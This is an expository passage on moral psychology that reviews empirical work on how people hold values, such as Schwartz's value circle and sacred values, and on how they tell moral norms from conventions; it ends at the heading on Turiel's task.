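# How people represent values and distinguish moral from nonmoral norms: the empirical findings

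## What is being asked when we ask how people represent values?

Moral psychology is the study of how people think, feel and act in matters of right and wrong. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, divide the field into research on moral behaviour, judgments, sanctions, emotions and communication. Some of the research on judgments is about how people hold values such as equality or security in mind, and how they separate moral wrongs from breaches of etiquette, law, religion or taste. Psychologists and anthropologists have studied these questions for about fifty years. Experimental philosophers, who test claims about concepts by surveying people instead of relying on their own intuitions, joined them more recently.

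Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987), in *Culture and moral development*, interviewed children and adults in the Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar, India, and in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood of Chicago, about acts that included a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with this, while the Indians judged it a serious transgression.

A researcher cannot conclude that the people of Bhubaneswar consider the widow's meal a *moral* wrong just because they call it wrong. People also call it wrong to eat with the fingers at a formal dinner or to park on the pavement. How serious they think the widow's meal is does not settle the matter either. A believer may find a breach of ritual far worse than a small lie, yet the lie is the more familiar example of a moral fault. In *Delineating the Moral Domain*, Machery (2012) doubts that seriousness will tell us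 much about the difference between moral and other norms.

So the researcher has to ask more questions. Would the meal still be wrong if the elders permitted it? Would it be wrong for a widow in Chicago? What reason do people give? Would they call it a moral matter, if their language has a word for that? Each of these questions presupposes some view of what makes a judgment moral, and the views differ.

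### Values, norms and their neighbours

A *value* is an abstract goal or ideal, such as equality or security, that a person treats as important across many situations. This is close to the definition used by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) describes values as desirable goals that reach beyond any one situation, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in someone's life. On this account, security and independence are values. Thirst is not, because it is a bodily need that a glass of water ends, and neither is a preference for blue ties, because it guides choices about only one kind of object.

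Some values are not moral values, so studying what people value is not enough to tell us what they think is morally required. Schwartz's list includes wealth, pleasure and an exciting life. Milton Rokeach, whose earlier survey Schwartz set out to improve, separated moral values such as honesty from competence values such as being logical.

Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an *attitude* as a person's general evaluation of a target, such as a politician, a workplace policy or a painting. Values can help to predict attitudes, so researchers measure the two separately. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, gives an example from the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people completed a values scale. The survey also measured an attitude by asking them how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more weight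 to conformity and tradition tended to agree less, while those who gave more weight to pleasure, or to the welfare of everyone, tended to agree more.

A *preference* is a liking for one thing over another that implies nothing about what other people should like or do. Someone who prefers tea to coffee does not think that other people should avoid coffee.

A *norm* does make such a claim, since it is a rule about what people should or should not do in a kind of situation. In *Did religion play a role in the evolution of morality?*, the philosopher Stich (2019) lists some norms that various groups endorse: do not steal, do not eat pork, eat with your right hand, cremate the dead, stand for the national anthem. He and Chandra Sripada argue that norms like these share several properties. People learn them from those around them and, once they have internalized a norm, want to comply with it and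 to punish those who do not, even when they expect no further benefit. The list mixes what many readers would call morality with religion and table manners, and the shared properties do not distinguish between them.

A *convention* is a norm that people think applies only locally and can be changed by agreement or authority. The standard example is a rule against wearing pyjamas to school. Whether a rule is a convention depends on how people regard it, so the same rule can be a convention in one community but not in another.

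A single resident of Bhubaneswar may have all of these. He cherishes tradition (a value), accepts the rule that widows abstain from fish (a norm), disapproves of the widow next door who eats fish (an attitude), and dislikes its taste (a preference). If he says that the elders could lift the rule and that she would then do no wrong, he treats the norm as a convention. Researchers disagree about what it would show if he denied this.

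### What "represent" means

To ask how people *represent* values or norms is to ask what the mind stores, how it organises what it stores, and what conclusions a person draws from it.

Tormala and Rucker report that the general view is now that people can store attitudes and retrieve them, although they may construct some afresh. Even this claim needs defending, because some social psychologists have argued that people have no standing attitudes and construct one whenever somebody asks. For norms, Stich and Sripada proposed a model with two inborn mechanisms. The first detects signs that a norm prevails in the surrounding culture, works out its content and passes that to the second, which keeps a database of the rules, detects violations, and produces the motives to comply and to punish.

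A further question is how the mind organises values and norms. Values might form a ranking, or a network in which some conflict with others. The mind might store all norms together, as Stich and Sripada's description allows, or it might keep moral norms separate and treat them differently.

People also draw inferences from their values. A child who thinks it wrong to push another child off a swing may conclude that it would also be wrong in a different school, or that a teacher's permission would not make it right. Such conclusions are among the few parts of this process that researchers can observe. Researchers cannot directly inspect how values are stored, so they collect judgments, ratings and reasons, and infer an arrangement that would produce them. More than one arrangement may fit.

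Values are also difficult to study through self-report questionnaires, because people may seldom deliberately consult the values they are describing. Schwartz (2022) holds that values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions, and do so mainly when an action would promote one cherished value but conflict with another.

### Two opposites of "moral"

The word "moral" has two opposites, and confusing them has caused a good deal of trouble. In *Ethics*, Frankena (1973) points out that "moral" sometimes means "morally right", the opposite of "immoral", and sometimes means "pertaining to morality", the opposite of "nonmoral". We use the second sense when we speak of a moral problem or a moral argument, or ask how morality differs from law, convention or religion.

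Whether a judgment is of the moral kind is a separate question from whether it is true, and a person can answer the first without having an opinion on the second. A slaveholder who declares that everyone has a duty to return runaways to their owners may well be making a moral judgment, rather than giving legal or financial advice, even though the judgment is abhorrent. If a friend warns you not to lend money to your cousin because you will never see it again, her judgment is prudential, and it may be entirely correct.

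The studies of how people tell moral from nonmoral norms concern the first question. When a researcher reports that people in Bhubaneswar regard the widow's meal as a moral wrong, this does not show whether the widow does wrong. Stich says the two tasks are easy to confuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, even some psychologists offer evidence that a judgment is moral rather than conventional, and then write as though they had shown it to be true.

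Machery argues that psychologists should study how people themselves distinguish moral from nonmoral norms, because people's readiness to obey a norm, to resist changing it or to punish those who break it depends on how they classify it. He is answering the objection that researchers should instead find out how the two kinds of norm really differ, whatever ordinary people think. He grants that for some purposes the real difference, if there is one, may be what matters. His argument seems right, but it doesn't show that people draw the distinction well.

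Describing a morality also commits the describer to very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, someone outside a group can accept an account of what the group's morality contains without thereby accepting anything about how to behave. Whether any argument leads from such facts to an obligation is a separate question.

That gap matters in practice for *value specification*, the task of stating, in a form a system can follow, which values should guide its behaviour. People doing this task can learn from a survey which values others hold, but they must still decide which of those values the system should follow.

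### The search for a definition of morality

After R. M. Hare published *The Language of Morals* in 1952, dozens of philosophers tried to list the features that a judgment or rule must have to count as moral, whether or not it is true. A researcher might hope to borrow a definition of "moral judgment" from their work.

These philosophers usually used the method of cases. A philosopher describes someone making a claim and asks whether it strikes him and his colleagues as a moral claim. After collecting clear examples on each side, he looks for conditions that all the moral claims meet and the others do not, then tests those conditions against new cases.

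Hare proposed that moral rules are *universalisable*, meaning that they contain no names or definite descriptions. This excludes "nobody should break a promise to Hare" but allows "nobody should break a promise". He also held that moral rules are prescriptive, meaning that they entail imperatives. Other philosophers proposed *overridingness*, meaning that a person's moral principles take precedence when they conflict with that person's other principles. Others pointed to *social sanction*, from neighbours' reproach to ostracism, sometimes together with the offender's guilt or shame. These criteria are formal because they don't restrict what a moral rule can be about. Stephen Toulmin and Kurt Baier thought that the definition should also restrict content. Toulmin thought that concern for the harmony of society is part of the meaning of "moral", and Baier thought that moral rules must be for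 the good of everyone alike.

Whether "Widows should not eat fish" counts as a moral rule can depend on which test we use. It contains no names, so it passes Hare's test. It also passes the test of sanction if neighbours shun a widow who breaks it. Whether it is overriding depends on what a believer would give up to keep it. An outsider applying Baier's condition will be inclined to say that it is not a moral rule, since it restricts widows and does nobody any visible good, but a believer may answer that the outsider has misjudged who benefits.

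None of these proposals was generally accepted. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in 1957 that many moral judgments are neither universalisable nor, in Hare's sense, prescriptive. Frankena replied in *MacIntyre On Defining Morality* that one of MacIntyre's arguments, if it worked, would work against every definition of "moral". Followers of Wittgenstein thought the word could not be defined, because the things we call moral resemble one another as members of a family do, with no single trait in common. Wallace and Walker, in their *Introduction* to a 1970 collection of these papers, allowed that the word may be vague in some of its uses, with a range of borderline cases. But Machery remarks that a vague concept can still have a describable content, and cites work on "mug" and "bowl".

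The parties also disagreed about their task. Hare, H. L. A. Hart and Alan Gewirth thought they were describing the concept of morality that people actually use. Frankena thought the task was to say how people *should* use it, and counted Richard Brandt and G. H. von Wright on his side. If a definition is meant to describe ordinary usage, a common use that doesn't fit it is evidence against it. But someone recommending an improved concept can reply that they propose to change that use.

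Stich gives two explanations for the failure. The first is that philosophers were looking for necessary and sufficient conditions, which later work on concepts suggests most concepts do not have. The second, which is more troubling for empirical work, is that the intuitions the method of cases relies on may differ between populations. If they do, philosophers who check their verdicts with colleagues learn, at best, about the concept held by people like themselves.

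If researchers build concern for welfare into the definition of a moral judgment, anyone who condemns the widow without thinking of harm is making a nonmoral judgment by definition. If they leave content out, they still have to choose among formal criteria, which philosophers never agreed on. Shweder and his colleagues took this second approach, separating people's ideas about the form of the moral from their ideas about what is moral so that the content could be discovered empirically.

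### Four families of method

Machery sorts the open questions into four groups. Do ordinary people distinguish moral norms from other norms? If people in modern Western societies do, is the distinction universal and ancient? On what basis do people draw it? Is it an evolved adaptation or a cultural invention? Researchers have studied these questions, and related ones about values, with four main kinds of method.

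| Method | What participants do | What researchers take as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaires | Rate or rank abstract values by their importance in their own lives | The order of importance, and which values go together |
| Follow-up questions about transgressions | Judge an act, then say whether it would be wrong with an authority's permission, or elsewhere, or at another time | Whether the judgment survives these changes, and the reasons people give |
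| Direct classification and free listing | Sort acts or judgments as moral or not, or list examples of their own | The participants' own use of the word "moral" |
| Ratings of conviction or objectivity | Say how far an attitude rests on their sense of right and wrong, or whether one side of a disagreement must be mistaken | The standing that people give to their own views |

Schwartz's 1994 questionnaire is typical of the first family. Respondents rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to their values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). High ratings for tradition in Bhubaneswar would help to explain why people there object to what the widow eats. They would not show that people consider it a moral wrong, because the scale does not measure that.

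Follow-up questions are meant to show whether a person treats a norm as moral or nonmoral. The best-known set is the moral/conventional task. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel created it by turning some of the criteria philosophers dispute into questions a young child can answer, so the same dispute applies to any study that uses the task.

Direct classification lets participants decide what marks a judgment as moral, so researchers don't have to. In a questionnaire that Machery designed with Stich and Joseph Henrich, people read 20 statements about what members of some culture think appropriate, for instance that fair-skinned people should use sunscreen on the beach. They say whether they agree, and then whether their judgment is a moral judgment or one of another kind. Asking both questions preserves Frankena's distinction, since a participant can reject the statement and still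 regard the rejection as a moral judgment. But the method depends on the word "moral", which may not mean the same to every speaker of English, and a translator may find no close equivalent.

Researchers who use ratings of conviction and objectivity ask about a person's own stance towards an issue and need no prior list of moral topics. These ratings can distinguish between two people who oppose the same policy, one as a matter of right and wrong and the other merely out of dislike.

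The four kinds of evidence can support different conclusions about the widow. A resident of Bhubaneswar could rate tradition as supremely important, insist that no elder could make the widow's meal permissible, and still call it a religious wrong when asked what kind of wrong it is.

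## How do people hold values in mind?

The social psychologist Gregory Maio proposed in 2010 that people represent values on three levels. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) describes the highest level as a system that connects values with one another. The middle level consists of single abstract values, such as equality or wealth, each with the importance a person attaches to it. The lowest level consists of *value instantiations*, the concrete situations, issues and acts that a person thinks of as examples of a value. A person's rating of how important tradition is doesn't show what they would give up for it, what they take the word to mean, or which acts it brings to mind, and these omissions roughly match the three levels.

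### The circle of values

Schwartz's theory is the most widely cited account of people's value systems. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) derives all values from the universal human needs to stay alive, coordinate with others and keep groups going. Moral foundations theory, another well-known inventory, covers only moral concerns, whereas Schwartz's list also includes pleasure and power.

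Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle in this order: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, and security. Benevolence is concern for the welfare of people one often meets, and universalism is concern for the welfare of everyone and of nature. Two values are close together if a person can pursue both in the same action, and far apart if pursuing one gets in the way of the other. For example, a young man who leaves the family workshop to see the world pursues both stimulation and self-direction, but he can't keep up his family's traditions by doing so.

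On the circle, openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz thinks of the circle as a continuum, which researchers may divide into as many values as they find useful. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided it into 19 in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012).

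Researchers usually find the circle by comparing many people's answers rather than by examining one person's. They ask a few hundred respondents to rate the values, then compute the correlation between each pair of values across respondents, which shows, for example, whether people who rate power highly also tend to rate achievement highly. They then use multidimensional scaling, which places each value as a point on a flat map, with more positively correlated values closer together. A number called Stress measures how badly the distances on the map misrepresent the correlations. The procedure does not depend on the theory, so the points could fall in any order.

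Values can correlate across a population without being linked in any individual's mind. For example, devout families might teach tradition and conformity together, and the two would then correlate even if nobody felt that they belonged together. Experiments provide better evidence of how individuals see these links. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe work in which researchers changed the importance that people gave to one type of value. The importance of neighbouring types moved in the same direction, that of opposite types moved the other way, and that of types at right angles did not change. We would expect this if individuals themselves feel that some values are compatible and others conflict.

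The circle is also useful for prediction. Religious people tend to give most weight to tradition, and the correlation between religiosity and each value declines in both directions around the circle from tradition to hedonism.

### Ruth and Colin use the scale differently

The European Social Survey uses a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire, in which respondents read 21 portraits of people and say how much each one is like them. Researchers reverse the answers where necessary so that higher numbers mean greater importance, then average the items for each value. Each respondent gets ten scores between 1 and 6. Suppose two respondents, Ruth and Colin, have the following scores.

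| Value | Ruth, raw | Ruth, centred | Colin, raw | Colin, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 4 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Achievement | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Hedonism | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Stimulation | 4 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Universalism | 6 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 6 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| Tradition | 5 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| Conformity | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Security | 5 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
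| Mean | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Ruth's raw score for tradition is higher than Colin's, but Ruth gives high scores to nearly everything. *Centring* subtracts a person's mean score from each of their scores. Tradition is then 0 for Ruth and +1 for Colin, which means it is of average importance to her but matters more to him than most other values do. Their raw scores for power differ by two points, but their centred scores are equal.

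Schwartz centres scores because, he argues, people act on trade-offs between values. Whether Colin misses a party to attend a family ceremony depends on how much tradition matters to him compared with pleasure, and we can learn little about that from his absolute scores. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the scale, recommends centred scores for comparing the priorities of people or groups and for correlating values with other variables.

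The correction may remove real differences along with habits of answering. Perhaps Colin gives low marks because values don't guide him much. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's mean rating can reflect how much values guide them, and may help predict, for example, their sense of direction in life. Centring also affects reported results. In a meta-analysis they cite, the correlation between power and agreeableness, a personality trait, was −.57 for centred ratings and −.25 for raw ones.

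Centring also forces the average correlation between values to be negative, even if nobody has ever felt two values conflict. A person's ten centred scores always add up to zero, so their sum has zero variance across people. If each value has the same variance *v*, and *r* is the average correlation between pairs, the variance of the sum is 10*v* + 90*rv*. Setting this to zero gives *r* = −1/9, or about −.11. Before centring, between 76% and 100% of the correlations are positive in the five samples for which Borg and Bardi report this.

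So a negative correlation between achievement and benevolence doesn't by itself show that the two conflict. The evidence for the circle is the order of the correlations, from highest to lowest. That order seems to depend much less on centring. Borg and Bardi note that raw and centred ratings both fit a flat map acceptably, although centring makes the circle rounder and lowers the Stress.

### Other countries

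Researchers have found roughly the same circle in more than 80 countries, but the broad oppositions hold up better than the ten separate values. Schwartz checks whether the items for each value occupy their own region of the map. All ten values had separate regions in only 30% of the 49 samples given his original survey, though in 76% at least eight were separate and no more than one neighbouring pair was mixed. With the 21 portraits, all ten were separate in 79% of 71 samples. But those samples were large and came from relatively rich countries, and Schwartz points out that the values separate better in such samples anyway.

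The original survey also requires people to have already put their values into words and to be able to bring them to mind, because they rate abstract words such as "equality". In the portrait questionnaire, they read about, for example, a woman who thinks it important never to annoy anyone, and need only recognise whether she is like them.

Values separate less clearly under confirmatory factor analysis, a stricter statistical method in which the researcher specifies beforehand which items measure which value, then tests whether the answers fit. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz report that early tests of this kind on the European Social Survey found correlations close to or above 1 between neighbouring values. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the items had not distinguished these values from each other.

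Comparing countries also requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each country. Researchers test for this in three steps. The same items must measure the same values everywhere (configural invariance). A given difference in how much people care about a value must produce the same difference in their answers in every country (metric invariance). People who care equally about a value must give the same answers wherever they live (scalar invariance). Without scalar invariance, one country may get a higher average merely because its translation of an item is easier to agree with.

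In *Bringing Values Back In*, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) applied these tests to European Social Survey data from 20 countries. They had to merge some neighbouring values, which left seven instead of ten. Configural and metric invariance held, but scalar invariance failed across the full set of countries. Researchers can therefore compare, for example, how strongly universalism is associated with attitudes to immigrants in Sweden and in Portugal, but they have much weaker grounds for saying that the Portuguese value tradition more than the Swedes do.

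People in most countries rank the values in a similar order. Benevolence usually comes first, followed by universalism, security and self-direction, and power comes last. Faulty translation could change a value's rank in one country, but it is unlikely to explain why power ranks near the bottom in more than fifty. A reluctance to admit to wanting power could explain it if people everywhere share that reluctance, so the similarity in rankings calls for some caution.

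Hanel, Maio and colleagues cite an estimate that country explains only 2–12% of the variation in how individuals rate values, so most of the variation is between people in the same country. Witte et al. (2020) object to national averages altogether, because averaging treats a country's inhabitants like items in a questionnaire about the country.

If people in different countries rate the same values about equally, their disagreement about the widow's fish is harder to explain by how much they value tradition or welfare in general. They may instead differ in what they think "tradition" and "welfare" mean, or in which acts they connect with each.

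### Which values mean similar things?

Correlations between importance ratings show which values people tend to care about together, but not which values they think of as alike. A doctor may connect wealth with helpfulness because her salary lets her work unpaid abroad for part of the year, even though she knows that wanting money often conflicts with wanting to help.

In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked people directly how similar values are in meaning. They ran seven studies with 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil. In one study, 109 psychology students rated all 120 pairs of 16 values by moving a slider from "completely different" to "extremely similar". The researchers used multidimensional scaling to map the values from the average ratings. They then compared this map with Schwartz's circle by rotating,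 flipping and resizing one to match the other as closely as possible. The fit was .86 on a measure that works like a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Participants | Fit to Schwartz's model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare 16 selected values with one another | 109 British students | .86 |
| Compare the ten basic values, with definitions | 111 in Britain, 69 in Brazil | .89 and .92 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten basic values | 156 students | .80 |
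| Compare specific values with the four broad groups | 107 recruited online | .68 |
| Place 57 values along Schwartz's two dimensions | 167 in Britain, 86 in Brazil | .73 and .72 |
| Sort 57 values into piles | 129 in Britain | .49 |
| Arrange 57 values on a screen | 152, mostly in Britain | .71 |

Coelho and colleagues conclude that the map of meanings and the map of motives broadly agree. In most of these studies, however, the researchers guided participants with Schwartz's theory by giving them his categories, his dimensions, or 16 values chosen to be well spaced around his circle. When participants had the least guidance, sorting all 57 values into piles of their own, the circle largely disappeared. Their map had one main dimension, with openness and self-enhancement at one end and conservation and self-transcendence at the other. This looks like a distinction between personal and social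 concerns. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the sorting method may explain this result, since some people make a few large piles and others make many small ones, and averaging them loses detail.

The study in which participants arranged the values on a screen is more encouraging for the theory, and is the only one that checked individuals. Of the 152 participants, 90 (59%) produced an arrangement that matched the circle better than chance, while the other 62 showed no reliable sign of it. People with more education were more likely to match the circle. Participants also rated how important each value was to them, and the map from these ratings matched the map from their arrangements fairly well (.74).

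Some departures from the circle make sense. When British students placed the values along Schwartz's dimensions, they put wisdom, inner harmony and true friendship on the self-enhancement side. The theory does not expect them there, but wisdom, for example, can help a person's career.

The agreement between the maps raises a difficulty for Schwartz. If people find "authority" and "social power" similar in meaning, they will probably rate them similarly, and a correlation between the ratings is not evidence of compatible motives. Some of the circle may come from vocabulary in this way, but probably not all of it. In an earlier study that Coelho and colleagues describe, the similarity in meaning of two values was only modestly related to how similarly people rated their importance (a correlation of −.26 between similarity and the gap in ratings). Similarity of meaning also doesn't obviously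 explain why, in the experiments on changing values, making one value more important to people made the opposite value less important.

### Typical examples of equality

Someone can rate equality as very important and still not notice that it is relevant to a particular situation. *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments, with students and school pupils in Wales, on whether the example of equality a person has just thought about affects how they behave next.

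The researchers needed two examples that differed in how typical they were but not in how wrong people thought they were. In a pilot study, 20 students rated discrimination against women at work as a more typical case than discrimination against left-handed people, and nearly all called both unacceptable.

In the first experiment, one group of students spent seven minutes listing reasons why equality matters when a company must choose between a man and a woman for executive vice-president. Another group did the same for a choice between a right-handed and a left-handed candidate. A control group listed reasons for liking their favourite drink at a coffee shop. Everyone then answered questions about the importance of equality, so all three groups had the value in mind.

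Next, in what they took to be a separate study, the students drew slips of paper that assigned them to a red or a blue team, and divided points between future members of the two teams. In one of the six tasks, the options ranged from 16 points for each team to 28 for one and 4 for the other. Students would begin a quiz with the average number of points that teammates had given to their own side, so they had a reason to be unfair. Each student's score was the points they gave their own team minus the points they gave the other. A score of 0 meant equal treatment, and 72 meant the greatest possible favouritism.

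In the later experiments, participants read a short story instead of listing reasons. For example, the story might describe how a cobbled floor hampered women in heels as they gave their presentations, or how the position of a lectern hampered left-handers.

| Participants | Typical and atypical victim | Favouritism after typical example | After atypical example | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
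| 90 psychology students | Woman; left-hander | 34.3 | 53.6 | 54.9 |
| 60 school pupils | Woman; left-hander | 13.4 | 30.4 | 43.4 |
| 60 undergraduates | Black applicant; applicant with an eye patch | 27.0 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| 77 undergraduates | Black applicant; left-hander | 22.6 | 35.6 | none |

Participants who had considered the typical example favoured their own team less in every experiment. The atypical example made no reliable difference compared with the control condition.

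Maio and colleagues found no sign of the most obvious explanation, that a typical example makes equality seem more important. In the first experiment, participants rated its importance at an average of 5.8 after the typical example and 5.6 after the atypical one, on a scale that goes up to 7, and the later experiments showed no significant difference either. Participants also did not seem to be reasoning by analogy from the job interview to the points, since they rated the story's relevance to their decision below 3 out of 10.

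Maio and colleagues think instead that a typical example makes people more likely to see the next situation as a matter of equality. In the last experiment, participants divided the points and then reported how much they had cared about success, protecting their own team, and equality. Those who had read about the Black applicant reported less concern for themselves and their team. Once the researchers controlled for these reports, the story participants had read made no further difference to how they divided the points.

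This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. People who have just divided points equally may well say that they were thinking of equality, even if something else motivated them. The researchers ran a statistical check for this, but with 77 participants and a single round of questions, it can't establish whether the thought of equality came before the decision. The difference in points in that experiment was also barely significant, and participants rated the supposedly typical story at 6.1 for typicality, against 5.2 for the other. Researchers using larger samples have often failed to replicate other experiments of that period in which a brief prompt changed later behaviour. The typical example had the stronger effect in all four comparisons, which is some evidence for the explanation, but the true effect may be smaller than the reported one.

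Even a modest effect would bear on how people represent values. Some psychologists had suggested that values exist mainly as collections of concrete cases. Maio and colleagues argue that people have both the cases and an abstract idea, perhaps formed from the cases. Their evidence is that changing the example changed people's behaviour but not their ratings of the abstract value, which are all that a value questionnaire measures.

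### Examples from Brazil, India and Britain

A questionnaire can measure how much people value equality but miss how they apply it. Hanel, Maio and colleagues cite research in which people in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans did but gave less support to equality between men and women. In Turkey, valuing equality was even slightly negatively related to support for gender equality.

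Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales to give examples of situations in which a value matters, including who is involved and what they do. The study covered 23 values, and about 30 to 40 people in each country responded to each. People in the same country mostly gave different examples, although the researchers had expected each country to have its own characteristic ones. Only seven examples in Brazil, seven in Britain and none in India came from at least half of the people asked about that value.

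A few contrasts were large. For protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. For creativity, 57% of the British mentioned art, compared with 6% of the Indians. But the Indian figures are hard to interpret because the Indian participants wrote in English and many of their answers were difficult to understand. The researchers left India out of their next study.

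In that study, 677 students in Brazil and Britain saw examples such as "saving water" and chose the value that each one promotes from a list of six. The researchers counted an example as correctly matched only if participants chose the original value significantly more often than any other answer. Brazilians matched 94 of 138 examples and the British 110 of 137, and they recognised many examples that people in their own country had seldom thought of. It seems that people in different places can agree that an example fits a value even if it comes to mind in only one of those places. However, choosing from a list is easier than thinking of an example, and offering only six values limits how much disagreement the study could detect.

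Brazilian and British participants still disagreed about some behaviours. Of those who saw "Living your own life and not following the crowd", 84% of the Brazilians considered it an example of self-discipline, while 83% of the British considered it an example of freedom. These two values lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. In *Mental Representations of Values and Behaviors*, Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2021) likewise found that people often connect one behaviour with several values, and suggested that this may help explain why values predict behaviour only weakly.

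Suppose a resident of Bhubaneswar and a resident of Hyde Park both rate respect for tradition at 5. The Bhubaneswar resident may think first of widows abstaining from fish, an example that may never occur to the Hyde Park resident. They can therefore disagree about whether a widow should eat fish even if neither holds an unusual value.

### Values that people refuse to sell

Some people say they would not give up certain things for any amount of money. Psychologists call these *sacred* or *protected values*. They don't fit easily into models that treat values as preferences, since in such models enough of one good can usually make up for the loss of another. They don't fit a rating scale either, because a respondent can rate both family security and pleasure a 7 but be willing to give up only one of them for money.

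In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) had people read about a hospital administrator who must decide whether to pay for a transplant that would save a young boy's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Readers thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between two dying boys, they thought better of him for taking his time. In the first case, they were offended that he had seriously compared a child's life with money.

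Such reactions have two possible explanations. People may represent a sacred value differently from an ordinary one, perhaps as a rule that forbids certain exchanges rather than as a quantity to be weighed. Or they may weigh it like any other value but call it priceless when an interviewer asks, because a decent person is expected to say so.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner questioned people who had said that certain harms were unacceptable however great the benefits. Many accepted the harm when it was small or unlikely enough, and fewer insisted on an absolute prohibition after trying to think of counterexamples. These findings give some support to the view that refusal is a stance, because at least some refusals are first answers that people revise once they consider more cases.

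Refusing to compromise on a sacred value seems to be more than a stance or a way of bargaining for more, because a better offer can make people angrier. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, put hypothetical peace deals to about 600 Israeli settlers, and to Palestinian refugees and students. Each deal required a concession over something many respondents held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added a large material benefit. In others, the opposing side also gave up something it held sacred. Respondents who regarded the matter as an ordinary, if important, interest reacted less angrily when the deal included the material benefit. Those who thought their side must never give way reacted more angrily when the benefit was added, but less angrily when the other side also gave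 up something sacred.

Both groups lived through the same conflict and had similar reasons to hold out for better terms, so bargaining alone doesn't explain why they reacted in opposite ways. Wounded pride might, but an offer of money for one's homeland is insulting only to someone who already thinks a homeland isn't something one sells. However, the deals were hypothetical, so nobody had to turn down actual money.

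In *The Price of Your Soul*, Gregory Berns and colleagues (2012) scanned participants' brains while they read statements that ranged from "You are a tea drinker" to "You support gay marriage". Afterwards, participants could earn up to $100 in real money for each statement by signing a document that contradicted their own view, or they could decline to put the statement up for sale. When participants read the statements they later refused to sell, they showed more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, two regions that earlier studies had linked to retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that people handle sacred values by looking up what is right or wrong rather than by calculating costs and benefits.

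The most useful part of this result is that the scans came before the sale, so people can't have produced the difference in activity to impress the buyer. The conclusion about rules is much less secure. These regions are active in many tasks besides retrieving rules, and people have probably thought longest and felt most strongly about the beliefs they won't sell. Stronger feelings or greater familiarity could therefore produce the difference in activity even if people represent all these beliefs in the same way. Signing a false statement about oneself is also a lie, so people may refuse to sign as much to stay honest as to protect the belief.

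The idea that people follow a rule about a sacred value fits their behaviour better than the idea that they give it infinite weight, provided that the rule is limited. If people gave a sacred value infinite weight, they would spend everything they had on it and accept no risk to it, but they do neither. Parents who would never sell a child's safety still accept the risk of driving their children to the seaside. Many people who refuse money for a sacred value will accept an exchange in which the other side sacrifices a sacred value of its own. People seem to hold both a value, which they often weigh against others, and a norm about what they may exchange it for. Some will qualify the norm when an interviewer presses them with examples, but people do that with ordinary rules as well.

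## Do people judge moral rules differently from conventions?

If a resident of Bhubaneswar insists that no elder could make the widow's meal permissible, they are treating the rule against it differently from a rule that elders could lift. Developmental psychologists built a test on this difference. They started with young children because the leading theories of the time implied that young children could not tell the two kinds of rule apart.

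Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought that moral reasoning develops in stages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that morality is at first just a set of rules that adults impose, and that behaving well means complying. Kohlberg thought that when children between about two and a half and six call an act wrong, they mean little more than that people usually get punished for it. On this view, young children think hitting a classmate and wearing pyjamas to school are wrong in the same way, because either will get them into trouble, and only older children separate morality from convention.

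Elliot Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, thought that children distinguish moral rules from conventions early on. A child who sees one classmate hit another can see that it hurts, and doesn't need an adult to say it is wrong. Wearing pyjamas to school does no visible harm, so a child has to learn the rule against it from other people. Turiel's account is *constructivist*, meaning that children work out moral rules for themselves by reasoning about what they experience. The child compares what happened with what would have happened without the blow, decides that it would have been better without it, and concludes that people ought not to hit each other.

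That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison alone. I may think it would be better if it rained tonight without thinking that anyone ought to make it rain. The child needs another premise, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Turiel doesn't make clear what that premise is or where the child gets it. But even if Turiel was wrong about how children learn the distinction, they might still draw it early, and he had a way of checking whether they do.

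### The task, step by step

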